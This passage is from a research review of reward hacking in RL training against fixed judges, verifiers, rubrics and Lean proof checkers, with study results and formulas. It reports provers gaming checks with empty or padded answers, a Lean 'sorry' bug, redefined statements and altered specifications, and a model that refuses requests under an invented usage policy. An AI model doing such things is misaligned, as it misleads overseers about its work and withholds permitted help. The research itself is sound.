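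With the weakest judges, the prover lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, and the judges accepted everything. The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220 wrong answers that the judges accepted, the prover set up the problem incorrectly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54 and misread a quantity in 28.

When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the larger prover gained 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Even with perfect rewards, the provers improved little in 150 steps, so there was only a small improvement for these experiments to detect.

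### Why accuracy seemed to rise during training

The accuracy of the answers sampled during training would have looked much more encouraging to a developer. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. Most of the rise that Wang checked came from sampling sharpening, meaning that the prover gave its most likely answer more often.

Suppose a prover gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, so its most likely answer is already right. If training raises the probability of the right answer to 90%, the accuracy of a random sample more than doubles, but the most likely answer stays the same.

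Wang compared the two measures after 50 steps of training against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Random-sample accuracy had risen by 13 points for the smaller prover and 23 for the larger one, but the accuracy of the most likely answer had changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither a detectable gain. On problems where the larger prover's most likely answer had been wrong, the accuracy of its random samples rose from 12% to 22%, so sharpening may not fully explain the gains.

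Sharpening helps anyone who samples a single answer. It also happened when the reward came from the answer key, so it isn't a sign of exploitation.

### Does a better judge prevent exploitation?

Better judges were harder to exploit in Wang's experiments. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69, where −1 would mean a better judge always had a lower fooled fraction. The 95% interval, −0.94 to −0.14, is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and provers. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Size was a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

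Another possibility is that the judge's lead over the prover matters more than its quality. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", meaning the prover. Wang measured the lead as

capability gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(prover's accuracy)

where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. The 0.5-billion-parameter prover with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40, and the larger prover with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 1.49. If a larger gap gave more protection, the first judge should have held out longer. Instead, its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other judge. A second pair of pairings also went against the prediction.

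These comparisons don't settle the question. The gap is the AUC minus a fixed number for each prover, so the two measures are hard to separate with only two provers and 12 pairings. The judge was also at least as large as the prover in every pairing but one. The one smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, was not much weaker than its prover, since it could solve 58.5% of the problems against the prover's 61%. Wang's results therefore provide little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the model they supervise.

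### Verifiers that do well on tests and badly in training

AUC measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones before training, but such measures can be misleading. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that fine-tuning a verifier improved its test results but made it worse to train against.

Their verifiers had the reference answer and only needed to decide whether the prover's answer matched it. A program with fixed rules was almost never wrong when it accepted an answer, but it rejected 14% of right answers on average, often because they were in an unexpected form. The researchers therefore asked a small language model for a second opinion on every answer that the program rejected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter prover with each setup and compared the best checkpoints on six math benchmarks:

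| Verifier | Average benchmark score | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | No |
| Rules and an untuned 1.5B model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned to verify | 55.6 | Yes |

The untuned verifier made the prover more correct, though it was far from perfect. Fine-tuning raised the verifier's recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73, both measured on answers the rules had rejected. Training against the fine-tuned verifier seemed to go well for about 450 iterations. Then the reward rose sharply while the true score, as measured by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The prover had learned to write a single character, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish.

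The untuned model had nearly the same weakness. When Huang and colleagues tested it with nearly empty answers of this kind, it accepted 24%, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect their prover was too weak to find the exploit.

A third model, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict directly instead of writing its reasoning first. It accepted about 1% or less of the fake answers in each of six categories. When the researchers trained a prover with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the true score. They recommend verifiers of this type because a prover can manipulate the text that a verifier writes before its verdict. But xVerify-3B was also larger and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the verdict directly.

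Using judges that reason seemed to help in a different setting, where provers answered general requests, such as creative writing, that have no reference answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also served as the gold check. Provers trained against judges that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern of rising reward and falling gold score. Provers trained against reasoning judges earned both high rewards and high gold scores.

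When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the prover, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, preferred the prover's creative-writing answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A high score from a stronger model is therefore weak evidence of quality until someone has read the answers.

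### Training with an exact measure of the truth

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. The prover explains why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to check them all.

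Suppose a policy blocks guests from deleting files. The features "guest" and "delete" are then enough to explain why it blocked a request. An explanation that lists all ten features also contains enough information, but eight of them are irrelevant. The true score combines precision and recall in a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two-feature explanation scores 1. The ten-feature one has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.33. A verifier that checks only whether the listed features are sufficient gives both the maximum score.

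Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter prover for 150 steps with the exact score and then with verifiers that had different flaws. Before training, the prover's true score on unfamiliar policies was 0.731.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only that the listed features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
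| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

Where a row has two numbers, they come from two separate runs. Training on the exact score raised the average to 0.871, so the prover was able to improve. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The prover had learned to pad its explanations, in one case listing eight features when three were enough.

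The verifier that checked only the decision failed because the prover almost always stated the decision correctly. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the prover's answers earned the same reward, so those steps provided no training signal. The outdated policy did little harm because it usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, even though its scores were often wrong.

The language-model judge also did no measurable harm, but it only had to identify which features an explanation mentioned, and a program compared them with the truth. With such an easy task and only one run, the result is weak evidence that a judge would be harmless if it had to assess correctness itself.

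The researchers repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with other software, settings and models. The true score was always lower than with exact rewards, by more than two standard errors in seven cases. But the difference was smaller than in the original experiment, 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22, and they couldn't explain why.

### When accuracy rises before it falls

Training against a frozen judge has made provers more accurate on harder tasks. Kenton and colleagues trained a prover against a single judge, and its accuracy on difficult math problems rose from slightly below 67% to a peak of 72.6% before declining. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so training against the judge achieved more than half of that gain.

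*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in medical and scientific questions. It used two verifiers, which scored each answer with a rubric, a list of what a good answer to that question should contain. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

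Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training verifier all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The panel's scores improved under the weak verifier, but much less than the reward did, and then leveled off.

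The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark. The prover trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Each setup had only one training run, but the medical results with the weak verifier were similar for provers of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

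Even training against the strong verifier didn't guarantee better answers. The panel of models preferred the trained prover's answers on 86% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original prover's on 78% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained prover's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalized mistakes. The prover had therefore exploited the rubric itself, so a verifier that applied it perfectly would not have prevented this.

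### What favors each outcome

The outcome of training depends on the verifier's precision and also on what the prover must do to trigger a false positive. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained provers on sums of decimal numbers, using a verifier that was perfect except for one added flaw. Random errors again only delayed learning, and so did rejecting right answers in a certain format. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then leveled off below its usual maximum, but when the word was "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero.

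The difference came from how the prover behaved when it used each word. It could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. To include "python", it wrote code and made up the output, so training rewarded a bad way of doing arithmetic. The initial false-positive rate didn't predict the outcome. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides, and so made more mistakes, caused only a plateau.

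Provers that often give wrong answers leave more room for exploitation. Zhou trained a prover on its own judgments, and it ended with 94% of its answers accepted but only 20% correct. When the prover could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points. A prover also needs some skill to find and use an exploit. One model that Arunkumar and colleagues tested showed no clear harm from the sufficiency check when it started from a true score of 0.672. After more preparatory training raised its starting score to 0.764, the same check lowered its true score by 0.087.

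On hard problems, a prover is more likely to exploit the verifier when it has no realistic way to improve. Difficulty depends on the prover's ability, since a demanding benchmark can still be easy for a strong model. The type of task also matters. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". Even with the answer key as the reward, the grader's knowledge corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Learning one fact rarely reveals another, whereas Kenton and colleagues' prover had mathematical ability that training could still bring out.

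The longer training continues, the more chances the prover has to find an exploit. The weakest of Wang's judges were mostly fooled within about 20 steps, while Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier lasted about 450 iterations. The experiments used different batch sizes and learning rates, so these numbers aren't directly comparable and don't provide a safe number of steps for another project.

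Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. They let the prover write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the prover learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak verifiers, the training reward gave no such signal and was highest at or near the end of training. The method can't detect flaws in the rubric itself because it uses the rubric as its standard.

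## Which weaknesses does a prover find, and what does it carry to new questions?

The first weakness a prover finds is usually the one its answers already hit most often. On new questions, it keeps general habits, such as a style of answering or a refusal to answer one kind of question, but it mostly doesn't repeat the specific wrong answers that earned rewards during training.

Lyu and colleagues studied how provers find weaknesses. Their judges compare the prover's answer with a reference answer, but they still accept some outputs that contain no answer at all, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers ranked these patterns by exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step:

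exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose the prover writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it only boasts that the answer is correct, and the judge accepts the boast 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about three rewarded exploits per step. Suppose another 0.5% promise a proof but never give one, and the judge accepts these 90% of the time. Their exposure is only about 1.2, even though the judge rejects them much less often. One run had nearly these rates, and the prover began to exploit the boast at around step 60.

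### Planting the patterns

The prover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never produced such patterns by itself. They made up 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the prover on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with 14 kinds of empty output. Each kind replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers, and these rates rotated across three starting provers. This changed how often the prover produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

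The prover exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. In 24 of the 36, four judges scored provers on hard and on easy problems. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and the last three were unseeded controls. Six later runs planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and the prover exploited the judge in all six.

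| Measure taken before training | Main runs where it ranked the first exploit highest | Two-pattern runs where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Prover's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start, since doubling it about halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In the main runs, provers did not start exploiting any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

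When the researchers blocked the winning pattern with a rule and repeated the run, the prover exploited a different weakness only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

The three unseeded controls showed no exploitation, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. This doesn't mean unseeded provers are safe in general, because Huang and colleagues' larger prover found similar empty outputs without seeding.

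### Why hard problems matter

The prover exploited the verifier only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not grow.

GRPO rewards an answer for beating the rest of its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted one gets

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

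The formula contains 7 and 8 because this version uses the sample standard deviation. When an exploit is the only one of eight answers the judge accepts, q is 1/8 and the exploit's advantage is about 2.5. When the judge also accepts five right answers, q is 6/8 and the advantage is about 0.5. In the runs, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

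An exploit's failed attempts also affect whether training reinforces it. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to f − q, where q is the judge's overall acceptance rate on that problem. A boast that works 60% of the time therefore has a positive average advantage on hard problems, where these judges accepted about 20% of answers, and a slightly negative one on easy problems, where they accepted about 65%. Right answers make the prover less likely to learn an exploit because they raise the acceptance rate that the exploit must beat. Adding this correction to exposure raised the AUC for separating exploited and unexploited patterns from 0.974 to 0.993.

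The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Without a monitor, all its runs on a hard dataset ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on an easier one.

Starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones does not prevent hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that, in coding tasks, this order led to hacking earlier than many alternatives did. They suggest that it concentrates the hard problems late in training, when right answers are too rare to compete with an exploit the prover has already discovered.

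### How one exploit displaces another

The same comparison explains why the first exploit may not last. Early in a run, the judge rejects most answers, so several patterns can have above-average acceptance rates, and the one with the highest exposure collects rewards fastest. As it spreads, it raises the average toward its own acceptance rate. After that, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can spread.

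In two of the runs, the judge accepted a lone symbol 69% of the time and an empty opening phrase 86% of the time. The prover produced the symbol about four times as often as the phrase, and exploited it first, at step 40. Use of the phrase rose sharply at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the symbol in both. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can replace the first exploit only if the prover still produces it. In another run, the prover had stopped producing that pattern, and the first exploit remained dominant.

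### Exploits that accompany good answers

The patterns in these experiments contain no solution, so a prover can only output them in place of right answers. A word or layout that the verifier favors can also appear in right answers, and training may then make both more common.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving a judge known biases. They added a bonus to the score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Hacking began between steps 68 and 116 for three features that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. It began at step 301 for a feature slightly less common in good answers, and at steps 460 and 478 for two whose odds of appearing were only about half as high in good answers. No hacking appeared in two of the eight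 settings, possibly because the prover rarely produced the feature. Six cases are few, but they closely follow the expected order, with hacking starting later for features less associated with good answers.

Egashira and colleagues found a similar result when their verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase. Rare phrases that tended to come with wrong answers faded. Rare phrases that came with right answers spread, and accuracy then leveled off too early because the verifier no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Common phrases that came with wrong answers led to collapse. A low starting frequency is therefore less reassuring when the pattern tends to appear in right answers.

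### Scattered and systematic errors

A verifier's errors may be scattered, so that it accepts a different wrong answer on each problem, or systematic, so that it accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) compared the two kinds of error using a model with only about 100,000 parameters. The model was given 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a task small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer exactly.

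On each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong number. The wrong number differed for every problem in the scattered version and was the same for all 64 in the systematic version, but the false-positive rate was identical. Before training, an average of 12.8% of the accepted output was wrong, and conditioning the model on acceptance would have left that share unchanged. After training, the share was 2.5% with scattered errors and 16.0% with systematic ones, and accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively.

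The difference arises because all the problems use the same parameters. An update that makes a number likelier on one problem can also make it likelier on others. Suppose the verifier accepts a certain wrong number on a share u of the problems, and accepts a share V of all answers. The number's advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, is 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. Averaged over the problems, this is

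u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With V = 0.5, a number that the verifier accepts on one problem in 64 averages −0.48, so training on the other 63 problems suppresses it. A number that the verifier accepts on every problem averages +0.5. This is the same condition as f − q above, because a judge's false-positive rate for a fixed output is the share of problems on which it accepts that output. V rises as the model improves, so training can reinforce a wrong answer early and suppress it later.

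The calculation assumes that the model gives the wrong number equally often on every problem and that all problems influence one another equally. In general, the outcome depends on whether the model tends to make the mistake on the problems where the verifier accepts it. When Li and colleagues removed the shared parameters by giving each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems with the same accepted error no longer mattered.

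The size of the effect depended heavily on the learning rate. At the standard rate, the ten systematic runs ended with between 2% and 56% of accepted output wrong, and the median was slightly below the starting share. At three times that rate, systematic errors grew in all ten runs, while scattered errors still shrank. At still higher rates, scattered errors grew too.

In another experiment, the verifier began with both kinds of error, and the researchers compared two repairs. One removed the 64 errors that shared a wrong number, and the other removed the 64 individual errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was above 97% in every case, so a developer watching it would not have noticed anything wrong. Li and colleagues planted the errors and have not tested the effect in a real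 language model.

### Wrong answers that stay with their question

Yue and Vance measured what carries over to questions the model never trained on. Their experiment with factual questions had 814 runs and used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

One grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen so that no pattern connected them. After the models were trained against this grader, it accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions, so the models had memorized which answers it rewarded. On new questions, it accepted 35% to 36% of their wrong answers, about what chance would give.

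Errors carried over better when they followed something the model could recognize in the question or in its own answer:

| What the grader did | Effect on new questions, relative to training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepted arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepted the wrong answers that one particular judge favors | 9% |
| Rejected right answers as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
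| Rejected right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

An exploit that works on any question can spread to all of a prover's answers. In one run without a KL penalty, the model gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, and its judge accepted it.

### A dozen verdicts and a lost category

A fixed judge can also discourage correct answers by rejecting them. With its default settings, one of Yue and Vance's judges accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, so the models never learned to admit ignorance. Yue and Vance made the judge stricter until it accepted only 35%. It then rejected any answer it rated less than about 98% likely to be correct, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 96%.

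Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 other former-state capital questions that it had answered correctly before. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

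To test whether those few verdicts were the cause, they built a grader that copied another strict judge's rejections, and varied only its verdicts on the 12 answers. When the grader rejected none of the 12, Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals. It refused 85% when the grader rejected four, and 97% when the grader rejected all 12. In a more lenient version of the test, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

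The model also turned the judge's uneven rejections into a clearer rule about when to refuse. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with that judge refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones.

The usual measures of exploitation don't show this damage, because the judge accepts no additional wrong answers. Overall refusal rates don't show it either. Strict judges made models refuse 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while random rejections that led to equally frequent refusals made them refuse 26.6. Developers can see the loss only if they count refusals separately for each kind of question.

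A verifier that wrongly rejects correct answers does less harm if the prover can present them another way. Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and one model learned to do its calculations in Chinese. Its accuracy rose later than usual but kept rising. Rephrasing doesn't help when a judge tends to reject answers in a whole category. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the model could also always get half a point by refusing to answer.

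Since so little of the grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance also tried a grader that didn't know the answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average this worked as well as the answer key, to within 0.2 points out of 100, and the models refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capital questions. It did 3.4 points worse in the one case out of six where the model was badly overconfident. These results all concern short factual answers.

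### What developers can predict before training

Developers can predict the first exploit fairly well if they already know which patterns to look for and the prover produces them often enough to count. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, 4,000 sampled answers from each starting prover were enough to find every pattern that could win. Developers can also look for early signs of which categories will be lost by checking on which kinds of question the judge tends to reject the untrained model's most consistent answers. Yue and Vance predicted individual refusals from the untrained model's internal activity with an AUC of 0.93.

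Exposure compares patterns within one run, where the training recipe is the same for all of them. Predicting when hacking will start under a different recipe is harder. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were hacks. Models reached that point sooner when more answers were sampled per problem, because rare exploits had more chances to appear.

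Their simulator tracks the probability of a right answer, a hack or another failure on each problem, and learns from earlier runs how each batch of rewards changes those probabilities. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted when hacking would typically begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes, with an error of 11.3%. The error was 23.5% when they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others. They also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, and hacking then began almost twice as late. But the method needs a detector for the hack and earlier runs with the same loophole.

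Exploits that nobody has listed or the prover almost never produces remain hard to predict. The research group EleutherAI tries to estimate the probability of rare exploits by starting the model's answer with reasoning that tends to lead to them. Its estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude. Exposure measured at the start of training also can't show which exploit will dominate at the end, because that depends on which patterns the prover is still producing once the first one has spread.

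## Are proof checkers and test suites safe to leave fixed?

A sound proof checker is safe to leave fixed, but only for the exact statement it checks, and only if the training program rewards what the checker really accepted. Test suites are riskier because they try a limited number of inputs, and a wrong program can get all of those right.

Much of the research on proof-writing models uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A prover writes a proof as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "apply this lemma". Lean turns the tactics into a complete proof. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a few standard axioms, no matter how long or strange the proof is or who wrote it.

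But the kernel handles only one step of a longer process, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Someone has to translate the problem into Lean, and other software has to run the check and report the result. So a fixed checker can fail in three places. The kernel could have a bug, the surrounding software could report a success that the kernel never approved, or the formal statement could differ from what its author meant. The known failures below all come from the software or the statements.

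### A verifier that no prover can fool

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, chose a task with a simple sound verifier. The prover receives two whole numbers and must give their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. It also sends a certificate made up of two more whole numbers, which may be negative. The verifier checks that:

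1. the claimed answer divides both of the original numbers;
2. the first number times the first part of the certificate, plus the second number times the second part, equals the claimed answer.

For 212 and 159, the prover answers 53 and sends the certificate 1 and −1. The first check passes because 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. The second passes because 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

No certificate can make a wrong answer pass both checks. The second check shows that the claimed answer is a sum of multiples of 212 and 159, so every common divisor of 212 and 159 must divide it. No common divisor can then be larger than the claimed answer, and the first check shows that the claimed answer is itself a common divisor. If the prover claims 51, it fails the first check. If it claims 1, it passes the first check but can't pass the second, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple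 of 53.

Amit and colleagues trained a model with fewer than 7 million parameters on examples that this verifier accepts. In one version, the examples also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the answer and the certificate.

| Training examples | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | — |
| Answers and certificates | 98.8% | 60.3% |
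| Answers, certificates and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The intermediate steps made the model better at proving its answers, while its accuracy stayed about the same. The true-positive rate rose from 61% to 98%, and because the false-positive rate is zero, acceptance is accuracy times the true-positive rate. The model also proved answers for some pairs of numbers that need more steps than its examples showed, so it had learned more than how to carry out those steps.

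The model learned by imitating accepted examples, and the researchers analyzed a reinforcement learning version only in theory. Soundness would protect that version too, but training would have to start from a model that already gets some proofs accepted.

### False proofs that the kernel never accepted

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, to write Lean proofs. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 32 attempts per theorem and a reward of 1 for each proof that passed their check. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a university mathematics competition. The small model solved 13 that the large one had missed, often using an unusual function that converts the size of a set into a natural number. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had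 discovered through reinforcement learning.

Within a day of DeepSeek-Prover V2's release, Lean users noticed that two of the published example proofs were incomplete (Zulip Chat Archive, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, 2025). Both proofs used "apply?", a command that searches Lean's library for a helpful lemma. If the search finds nothing that completes the proof, the command fills the gap with "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof.

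Lean normally warns about this marker. But in the old version that DeepSeek used, the command could suppress warnings and errors when the proof also left a certain technical detail about types unresolved, and the unusual function left it unresolved. Lean never added the theorem to its list of proved results, but it didn't report an error. DeepSeek's checking program apparently relied on Lean's warnings and errors, as the program for its previous prover had.

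The forum users found three false proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, a collection of mostly high-school competition problems. The miniF2F proof was the only one of 439 published solutions that failed their checks. According to posts in the Zulip Chat Archive, by August 2025 DeepSeek had revised its paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but described the behavior as absent from the large model's output. One user questioned this because the false miniF2F proof seemed to have come from the large model, whose corrected results included one fewer solved problem.

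The bug did not affect the large model's PutnamBench score. George Tsoukalas, who runs the benchmark's leaderboard, checked all 49 proofs with a stricter program called SafeVerify, and all passed. The score still dropped to 47, the number that *Goedel-Prover-V2* cites, because two of the formal statements were much easier than the problems they were meant to express.

*LeanTree* (2025) describes the case as reinforcement learning exploiting a flaw in the checking software. This is plausible, since a developer of DeepSeek's previous prover had never seen that prover use the command. But the evidence is indirect, because the published proofs don't show whether the trick became more common during training. The trick was also rare in the miniF2F solutions, although it could in principle have "proved" almost anything. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues trained on problems the model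 could already solve some of the time, so training rewarded correct proofs as well as the trick.

*NanoProof* (2026) reports a similar problem with different software. Its prover used the Lean REPL, a program through which other software can send Lean one tactic at a time. An old version of the REPL did not have the kernel check everything the tactics produced, and it accepted 12 false proofs that the prover found for miniF2F validation problems. The developers now check every finished proof directly in Lean.

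These flaws were easier to fix than a judge's blind spots, because the developers already had a reliable checker and only had to make sure they were using it. But a single extra check may not be enough. A Lean command that lists the axioms behind a theorem would have exposed DeepSeek's false proofs, but in a newer version of Lean, the same command had a bug that could make it report that an unproved theorem depended on no axioms.

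Provers can also cheat by changing what a theorem means. One forum user redefined the square-root symbol so that √x meant x, and then "proved" that √2 = 2. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the redefined statement is true. SafeVerify rejected it after comparing the statement with the original.

Lean now has a stricter checking program, comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms. Lean's own AI leaderboard requires solutions to pass it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that comparator doesn't cover every weakness, and they recommend using the strictest available checks for the training reward as well as for the final evaluation. Checks added only at the final evaluation will catch false proofs after training has already rewarded them.

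### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

No proof check can detect that a statement was translated incorrectly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and Lean confirmed a serious defect for 398 of them, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. Many of the versions overlap, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

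Some errors make a problem impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a − b + b = a, which looks true, fails for a = 2 and b = 3. A prover can't earn a reward on such a problem, so the problem wastes training time but doesn't reinforce an exploit.

Other errors make a problem trivial. An early version of one CombiBench problem concerned a repeating sequence and its shortest period, N. The formal statement assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but it did not exclude zero. Shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a period, and the assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics. According to the forum users, DeepSeek's revised paper includes an example of its model exploiting contradictory assumptions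 in a CombiBench problem.

One bad statement probably does little harm to a training run. But if a translation program makes the same mistake in hundreds of statements, the prover can learn to look for it, just as it can learn a judge's systematic errors. Developers often translate training problems automatically, and some of DeepSeek's were translated this way. Software can search for counterexamples and contradictions, but it can't determine whether a statement captures what a person meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to look for such mismatches, and a person still had to confirm the results.

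### Programs that must meet a specification

A program can also have a formal statement of correctness, called a specification. Suppose a program has to find a number in a list. Its specification might require that:

- the program returns a position between zero and the length of the list;
- if the position is inside the list, the number is there;
- the number doesn't appear anywhere earlier.

If the prover could delete the last two conditions, a program that always returned zero would pass. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs and prove them correct. They guarded against this cheating with two checks that can reject a program the verifier accepts. The first extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. The second looks for commands that make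 the verifier assume something without proof.

The reward ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

| What the prover submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A program with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
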